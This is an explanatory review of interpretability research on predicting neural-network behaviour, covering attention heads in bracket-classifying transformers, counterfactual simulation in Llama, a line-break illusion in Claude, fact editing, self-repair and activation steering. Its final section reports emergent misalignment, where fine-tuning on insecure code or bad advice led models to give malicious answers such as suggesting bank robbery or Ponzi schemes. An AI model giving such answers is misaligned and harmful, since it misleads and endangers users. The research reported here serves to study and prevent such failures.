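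Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute have made the problem easier by simplifying the cell. They removed genes from a related bacterium until almost every remaining gene was needed for life or for reasonably fast growth. One version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes. Even for these simplified cells, the list of parts is incomplete. When the team announced a slightly smaller version in 2016, they didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes did.

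Breuer and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, used flux balance analysis to predict which genes are essential in JCVI-syn3A. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with experimental results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure gives no credit for calling every gene essential. In the experiments, 92% of the genes in the model were essential or nearly so, but the model predicted 79%, so some genes must do something important that the model leaves out.

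Thornburg and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, went on to simulate the cell's whole life of about 100 minutes, including where its molecules are and how its shape changes as it divides. The simulation reproduced the measured doubling time, the number of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) and how long RNA molecules last. No two simulated cells were the same, because many important molecules are present in small numbers and chance affects which ones meet. The team also used measurements of growing cells to guide how the simulated cell changes shape. The simulation's agreement with real cells is therefore better evidence that the parts fit together than that the model can predict how a cell will respond to something new.

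The *M. genitalium* model covered far more processes than flux balance analysis does, but many of its values were borrowed or uncertain, and the extra detail brought no obvious gain in predicting essential genes. Detail helps only if researchers can measure it well enough. For JCVI-syn3A, researchers can use the simulation of a cell's whole life to answer questions outside the scope of flux balance analysis, such as how unequally a dividing cell shares out its proteins.

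### What the successful simulations share

The best results came from narrow questions. Passini and colleagues predicted whether a cell's voltage would recover, flux balance analysis predicts whether a bacterium can grow, and Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether one neuron would fire. Many errors in the details don't change these answers. By contrast, a fly must move six legs at the right times to walk, and small errors can add up until it falls over.

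Measured dynamics also matter. Heart models use data on how quickly and strongly each channel responds, and on how each drug changes that response. A connectome doesn't include this kind of information, so fly models use borrowed, assumed or fitted values instead. The fly models did best on short pathways, where the assumptions had fewer chances to introduce errors.

A strong constraint can partly make up for missing measurements of the dynamics. Conservation of matter rules out most combinations of reaction rates, even when the enzymes' speeds are unknown. The requirement to detect motion likewise ruled out most, but not all, settings of the fly's visual system.

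AI researchers can read every weight in a neural network, so they don't face the fly models' unknown settings or anything like the worm's drifting signals. But constraints are harder to find, since nothing in a language model has to balance as sugar does in a bacterium. Training forces a network to do well on its training data, much as the motion task constrained the fly model, but that constraint weakens on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, the crabs' stomach rhythms looked alike until extreme conditions exposed the differences between the circuits. Predictions from a partial description of a network should therefore be most reliable for a narrow outcome on inputs similar to its training data, where it is also easiest to test the network directly.

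## Experiments that predict a network's answers to new inputs

The most direct test of whether knowing a network's components predicts its behaviour is to study the components on one set of inputs, forecast the network's answers to a different set, and check the forecasts. Few researchers have done this. Researchers more often test an explanation by changing a component and seeing whether the output changes as expected, usually on the same kind of input that suggested the explanation.

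Two teams forecast networks' behaviour on new inputs with some success, but came to different conclusions about which components to look at. One found that parts of a network could predict a behaviour even when they worked against it, while the other found that the most reliable predictors were the parts the network used to produce its answers.

### Two rules for judging brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Either of two rules would label the training strings correctly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

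| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where the team used such strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Training |
| `((()` | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | Final test only |

The last string breaks the nesting rule at its third symbol, because by then it has two closing brackets but only one opening bracket. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data, so a network could learn either rule and still label that data perfectly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

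The team then gave the networks 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks labelled every string valid, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of them invalid, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Most of the others fell in between. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights, or in the order of their training data, could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of these strings they labelled valid.

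Eighteen single-layer networks instead classified a new string as valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise. They couldn't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a mechanism that formed early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on ordinary inputs can determine a network's answers on unusual ones, which would matter to a safety team.

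### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues examined a network's attention heads on familiar strings to forecast which rule the network would follow. The network gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so they measured each head's attention from that marker to each bracket. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. Some heads gave every violation more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less. The team called a head hierarchical if it separated the positions in this way on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds.

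Such a head carries information that the nesting rule needs and the counting rule doesn't, so the team expected networks with one to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings according to the nesting rule. But only 68% of the networks that labelled most of the strings this way had such a head, so the forecast missed the rest. The 96% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two-layer networks leaned strongly towards nesting anyway.

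Li and colleagues therefore compared several forecasts on networks they had held back. They scored each forecast by its AUC, which here is the chance that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | Networks held back at random | Networks with unseen training settings |
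| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. When networks with the same settings had already been tested, the settings predicted a new network's behaviour better than its attention heads did. The settings were almost no help when they differed from those already tested, but the attention heads remained useful. This is encouraging because developers often want to predict the behaviour of a network that differs from any they have tested.

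Running the network would still have been far easier, because a few strings like `())(` reveal which rule it follows. Li and colleagues held these strings back only to create a test. Their method would be valuable if nobody had thought of such strings, but then nobody would know to look for heads that track violations of the nesting rule either. The general statistics avoid part of this problem because they don't refer to that rule. But a program still had to learn what the statistics meant from other networks, whose answers to the new strings the team already knew.

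### Heads that worked against the rule

A natural explanation of these forecasts is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, forcing all of a network's heads to spread their attention evenly. They distinguished two types of hierarchical head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always pay more attention to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** pay more attention to violations if the whole string has too many closing brackets, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

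When Li and colleagues ablated violation-detecting heads, the networks followed the nesting rule less often on the new strings, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. But networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule more often after those heads were ablated, so the heads worked against the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. The pattern was the same when the team ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average.

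This result depends on sorting the heads by what they did on the new strings. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When the team instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster could observe, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head follow the nesting rule less. The study therefore shows that a pattern can predict a behaviour while working against it, but not that most of the patterns behind the forecasts did so.

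Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed accuracy on new strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that these heads hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If they are right, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Similarly, the differences between the crabs' stomach circuits appeared only under extreme conditions.

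### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's auxiliary.

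For the sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives the question "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All the networks handled familiar sentences perfectly, but their performance varied on sentences like this one.

The team searched the first three layers for heads that paid substantial attention to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found such heads in 59 of the 79 networks. About 76% of those 59 followed the main-clause rule, meaning they mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences. Of all the networks that followed the rule, 85% had such a head, so about 53 of the 79 networks followed it. Guessing that they all did would have been right about 67% of the time, and using the heads raises this to about 72%. The heads carried some information (their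 AUC was 0.76) but were far from a reliable predictor.

Ablating these heads changed performance on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, which gave no evidence that the heads supported or opposed the rule. The more surprising result from the bracket networks, where some predictive heads worked against the rule, is therefore not a general pattern.

### Transplanting activity in Llama

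In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They let it answer and then used its internal activity to predict whether the answer was correct. They didn't try to predict what it would say.

They gave it five tasks. The first four were to pick the name that occurs only once in a sentence (as in the Mary-and-John task), decide whether a price lies between two others, name the country a city is in, and answer multiple-choice exam questions. For the fifth, they instructed it in the system prompt to pretend it knew nothing about the Harry Potter books, and they counted an answer as wrong if it revealed that a passage came from the books.

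Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model reached its answer by its usual route. For the names task, it works as follows:

1. **Describe the mechanism.** Earlier research suggested that a model solving this task first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then gives the name in that position.
2. **Find where the model stores the position.** The researchers take pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and copy part of its activity from one to the other. If the copied part means "second", the model should now give the second name in the receiving prompt. A training procedure searches for the directions of activity that make this work most reliably.
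3. **Run the model on a new prompt.** Suppose that the prompt is about Li Bai and Du Fu, written in Chinese characters, and the model answers "Li Bai", the first name. The researchers record its activity along the directions they found.
4. **Transplant that activity into old prompts.** In each one, the model should now give the first name, even where the second was originally correct.
5. **Count how often this works.** If nearly every transplant has the expected effect, the method predicts that the answer to the new prompt is correct. If many fail, it predicts an error.

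The idea is that a correct answer usually comes from a clear signal that has the same effect in other prompts. If the signal is weak or unclear, the model may have reached its answer in some other way, so the answer is less trustworthy.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence, the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its own answer. They also used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary probes read activity from a place chosen without reference to the mechanism. They fitted all the methods on familiar prompts, then tested them on prompts altered by changes such as typing errors, rewording or translation into another language.

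The table gives the AUC for one changed version of each task. The AUC here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, in Chinese | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Prices, in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
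| Countries, with Japanese labels | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in all of these tests, and in eight of the ten tests on changed prompts. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, where an ordinary probe did slightly better on three of the five tasks.

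A further experiment with the countries task shows why the changes matter. The prompts included two worked examples, and the team varied the country of the example cities. With Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as counterfactual simulation did, with an AUC of 0.93. With Surinamese cities, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of its confidence fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

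### Where counterfactual simulation is weaker

The method's advantages were smallest where researchers knew least about the mechanism. The exam covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, but Huang and colleagues had a description only of how the model picks one of several listed options. That process can work perfectly even when the model gets the algebra wrong. By contrast, the names and prices tasks have a short, known procedure that covers nearly everything needed for a right answer.

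The score can also depend on how researchers read the model's output. For prices in another currency, counterfactual simulation reached 0.86 only when the team specified which words counted as "yes" and "no". A simpler version that used the probabilities of the output tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

An AUC can also make a warning system seem more useful than it would be in practice, because the team tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers. An AUC of 0.86 could mean, for example, that a method flags 78% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. If the model is right 91% of the time, 1,000 answers include 90 wrong ones and 910 right ones. The method would flag about 70 of the wrong answers and about 200 of the right ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong. The same problem arises when polygenic scores are used to predict diseases that most people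 never get.

The method takes more computation than running the model, since it needs the model's answer and then a separate run for each transplant. Testing the model is therefore still the better way to find out what it will output. The method could be useful when the model has already produced an answer and nobody knows the right one, because running the model again doesn't supply it. People could use the method to pick out doubtful answers and check those first.

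### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most robust signs of a correct answer come from components that help to cause it, while Li and colleagues conclude that a component can indicate a correct answer without helping to cause it. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared many networks, while Huang and colleagues mainly compared answers from a single network.

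In a comparison between networks, a pattern can predict a behaviour just by accompanying it. Training that leads a network to the nesting rule may also tend to produce sign-matching heads, even if those heads interfere with the rule. Geneticists' marker variants work in the same way, as do the random sets of genes that predict breast cancer survival. Such markers predict best in populations similar to the one in which researchers found them. The hierarchical heads also predicted less well under new training settings, where their AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

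Knowing that a network contains a particular head doesn't help predict how its answers will differ between prompts, because the head is there for every prompt. A useful predictor must vary from one prompt to the next and still matter when the wording changes. A probe may learn features that happen to accompany mistakes in familiar prompts, and translating the prompt may remove those features. The signal for "first" or "second" is more reliable because the answer depends on it.

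Neither team tested this explanation directly. One test would be to look for Li and colleagues' heads in networks with a quite different design. If the heads are only markers, they should be much less predictive there, while a mechanism that the nesting rule requires should still be predictive.

Even if the explanation is right, a component that affects a network's answers may not predict them well. Huang and colleagues found some activity in Llama's early layers that strongly affected the answers but did little to predict whether they were correct. They suggest that the model computes this information easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Li and colleagues' ablations also suggest that a component's effect on familiar inputs may reveal little about its effect on new ones. Counterfactual simulation uses familiar prompts to locate the mechanism, so it will work on new prompts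 only if the mechanism stays in the same place, as it seems to have done when the names were in Chinese.

### A visual illusion for Claude

A third way to forecast a network's answers is to start with a mechanism and look for an unusual input that should disrupt it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width, such as an old email. This is harder for a language model than for a person who can see the edge of the page, because the model receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

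Suppose lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The model has just written "also called" and must name a chemical element. "Tin" fits on the line, but "aluminum" and the space before it don't, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum". To get this right, it has to estimate the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word.

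Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position along a curve in its activity. The curve twists through about six dimensions, and ten features each cover a stretch of it. Some attention heads compare this position with a similar representation of the line width to estimate how much room is left. When the team removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the activity for another count could change whether the model started a new line.

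The heads that count normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where the current line began. The team looked for texts in which these heads behave differently and found that in git diffs, which record changes to computer code, the heads also attend to "@@", the symbols that mark the start of a section. This suggested that putting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the model's tracking of where the line began.

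When the sentence about aluminium contained "@@", the heads divided their attention between the symbols and the real line break, and the model became much less likely to start a new line. The trick also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with the arrowheads that make one line look longer than another.

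To check that the effect was specific, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. With the original prompt, a line break had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this only moderately and left a line break as the most likely output. A few, mainly ones that occur in code, such as ">>" and "||", had a large effect. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

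This is a real forecast about a new input, and the comparison with other pairs makes coincidence unlikely. It resembles the earlier case in which Wang and colleagues confused GPT-2 Small by repeating Mary's name. As in that case, a search made without knowing the mechanism could have found similar failures, since several of the 180 pairs caused them. But someone would first have had to think of inserting pairs of symbols, and knowing the mechanism led to both that idea and a particular pair. The forecast also didn't specify how much worse the model would do.

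Other research on line breaks suggests that a mechanism's importance can depend on line length. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the activity representing the character count from a language model made little difference at familiar line widths, but the errors grew as the lines got wider. The shape of the representation also changed. A helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant activity for counts of 20 to 150 characters, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Predictions based on the curve for ordinary lines could therefore be badly wrong for very long ones.

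### Explanations that did not carry over

The Chinchilla circuit that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised comes from a 2023 Google DeepMind study of how the model gets from the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. The team found a small group of attention heads that help to select the letter. Part of their explanation was that these heads represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". This explained the heads' behaviour well for ordinary questions with options A to D, but only partly when the team replaced those letters with random ones.

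Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with other letters seems like a very small change, since a person who can use one list can use the other. The heads must have been doing more than recording positions in a list. The explanation was partly right, but the original questions couldn't reveal what it left out, because with standard labels the second item is always labelled B.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary translation model. When translating into Spanish, the model has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "doctor". Suppose that every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for these people might represent "doctor" or "male", and no amount of this data could show which. The model may be choosing gender by profession, which would be a bias, if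 the neuron represents "doctor", but the neuron may only be recording the person's gender as given in the sentence if it represents "male". Sentences about female doctors would distinguish the two, just as `())(` distinguishes counting from nesting.

Features from sparse autoencoders pose a further difficulty because they depend on the text researchers use to find them. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had identified from a model's activity on chat-formatted text. It did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A team that found no refusal feature in one set of texts might therefore be wrong to conclude that the model has none. Steering with such features can also work inconsistently across inputs.

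Some features may be more than accidents of the data, but a label such as "refusal" describes the examples that someone has looked at. A forecast for other inputs depends on the feature meaning the same thing there. Researchers can test whether it does, and they should before relying on the forecast.

### What a predictive claim should include

Lee and colleagues think interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, but only if its claims meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in other runs and under small changes to the input. And it should be predictive, stating what will happen in conditions that nobody has tested.

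They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Explanations that rely on attention fail all three, which seems too harsh given Li and colleagues' results, since an attention pattern can explain poorly how a network works and still help predict its answers.

Lee and colleagues also argue that a vague statement about the shape of a model's representations predicts very little. If researchers think two concepts lie too close together in a model, they should name the measure of closeness and the failures they expect. Otherwise, they can choose whichever measure fits the results. Li and colleagues were fairly specific, defining a hierarchical head by a numerical threshold and naming the rule it should predict.

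Predicting a model's answers from a weakness in its training data also requires evidence about what that particular model has learned. Lee and colleagues discuss a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In popular datasets, models could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences, so researchers worried that models trained on both would use the same shortcut. Later work found that they don't necessarily do so.

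These standards don't require a comparison with simpler methods, so a claim could meet all three and still reveal less than running the model a few times. The comparison with training settings was one of the most informative parts of Li and colleagues' study because it showed in which cases looking inside the model added information.

### A public test on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition intended as a harder test with larger models. It uses difficult mathematics problems and some of the best entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change.

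The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, and adding irrelevant information or typing errors. Mathematicians have written each problem's solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers and calculate the new answer automatically. If a model solves the original but fails on most of the changed versions, the right prediction is that it isn't robust. The organisers leave out cases with unclear results.

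Even strong models can fail this way. In the organisers' trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, solved one geometry problem every time in its original form but only 60% of the time after rewording. Adding typing errors to another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to show that the changes can cause failures, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens.

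The organisers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, in a test where random guessing should be right 50% of the time. A probe that read the model's activity at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points, so it may have been little better than guessing. A classifier that used signals of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, give or take 10 points. Neither method required anyone to identify a mechanism, so these scores are a baseline for interpretability methods to beat.

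The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models. Entrants may use weights, activity, token probabilities or anything else they can measure from outside the model. Their programs have an hour for each problem on a machine with eight powerful processors, which could be enough to reword the problem and see whether the model still solves it. A program could also do better by learning which models tend to be fragile, much as the training settings helped in the bracket experiment. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each type of change, which should help reveal shortcuts like this.

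The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists a 25 October 2026 deadline for entries and a workshop on 11 December. No results seem to have been public by early December. The most informative comparison will be between entries that looked inside the models and the best entries that didn't, because a high score alone won't show that knowing a model's components helped.

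## Experiments that change a component or retrain the network

Developers also want to change networks, for example to correct a factual error or suppress an unwanted behaviour, and to predict the side effects. In medicine, knowing what the gene *BCL11A* does led to a treatment that worked much as expected. So far, knowing what a component of a neural network does has been a less reliable guide to the effects of changing it.

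### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with a technique called causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
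2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original activity at one position and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, that activity carried information about the fact.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the copied activity restores. For example, if copying in some activity raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

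On average, the effects were largest in fairly early layers, where ROME also worked well, so tracing seemed to show where to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. They then used ROME at each of nine layers in turn to replace each fact with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

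Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change, yet editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

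These figures make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

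They also checked whether the edits had side effects on similar subjects. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in should not change its answer for Marseille. Tracing was no better at predicting which edits would have these side effects.

They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing locates the information while the model recalls a fact, but an editor needs to know where a change will have the desired effect.

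### Self-repair after ablation

A component may be important even if ablating it changes little, though researchers usually assume otherwise. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small had already cast doubt on that assumption. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model tested on 1,209 prompts about facts.

The researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage should spread.

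When the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these reactions were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss. The researchers who found the backup heads had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this behaviour, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

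Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single attention heads from several families of models, using ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated and did better without the head. No simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fitted the data.

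Some of the repair is just arithmetic. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor, S′, is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the right token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

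If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head, the neuron that most often ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair did so on only 16% of the tokens examined.

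Self-repair is another reason not to dismiss a component just because ablating it changes little. Ablation can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so some of the network's response may not reflect how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they should stand out even after repair. That seems reasonable for deciding which heads belong in a circuit, but it doesn't help predict how much worse the model will perform without one of them.

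### How reliably steering works

In the simplest form of steering, researchers take the model's average activity on examples that show a behaviour, subtract its average activity on examples that don't, and add the resulting direction to the model's activity. If this direction represents the behaviour, adding it should have much the same effect on every input.

Steering often fails to change a model's behaviour as intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that for several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors made with seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the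 opposite of what was intended. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models, where earlier researchers had tested them on only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Researchers can partly predict these failures from the network's activity. Braun (2026) compared 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activity between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when activity with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the steering direction. These are useful checks before steering, but they apply to a behaviour as a whole, not to single inputs.

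Newer steering methods are stronger. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a chosen concept. In one comparison on the smaller model, the simple difference method raised the score by 0.31, putting a short written instruction before the question raised it by 0.96, and the strongest steering method raised it by 1.31.

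Prompting is a good baseline because it requires no knowledge of the network's components. None of the steering methods expressed concepts more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more side effects. The team measured side effects with tests of fluency, mathematics, truthfulness and other qualities. When users wrote in other languages, the concept usually still appeared, but for 11 of 13 methods, including prompting, the answers lost more relevance to the question than in English. Steering has the advantage of adjustable strength.

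Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports more encouraging results for average effects. The effect of steering on one set of examples predicted its effect on a held-out set with a correlation of 0.945. But steering settings that passed tests of the model's other abilities could still damage abilities the tests didn't cover.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Lee and colleagues point out that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and that several features can influence the same behaviour. They contrast this with networks that engineers build around concepts chosen by experts. In one such network, which assessed arthritis from knee X-rays, doctors could correct the concepts directly, and the results improved significantly. Language models have no such labelled concepts, so researchers have to find out what a steering direction will affect.

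Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict these side effects before steering. They first measured the actual effects in three models. They steered about 50 behaviours in each, such as thoroughness and refusal, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per steered model. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average.

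The best version of the common rule of thumb that similar directions have similar effects explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, so a symmetric measure like similarity can't fully predict them. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

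The team's own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered answers. They fitted a table of numbers, W, that estimates how activity at the steering layer carries through to a layer a little later. For each behaviour j, they also trained a probe, r_j, to recognise it from the activity at that later layer. If v_i is the direction for steering behaviour i, then

predicted effect on behaviour j = (Wv_i) · r_j.

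The table shows how well different methods ranked the side effects of steering a behaviour, without any data from steering that behaviour. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from W and the probes | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
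| Agreement between two halves of the real measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast from internals is clearly more accurate than comparing directions, but still far less accurate than measurement noise would allow. Results from other interventions were more useful, as in the virtual cell experiments. They also took much more work to obtain than W and the probes, which needed only about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers.

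The forecast did better at predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most was better than the forecast at identifying the largest effects. Anyone who can make this forecast can also steer the model and look at its answers, so the forecast is mainly useful for deciding, with little computation, which side effects to test first.

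### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining can change all of a network's weights at once, which makes its effects even harder to predict. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary jailbreak because the model may still refuse openly harmful requests.

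Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ways to make money quickly, its answer included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on just a few hundred good examples largely removed the effect, even when the examples came from a different subject.

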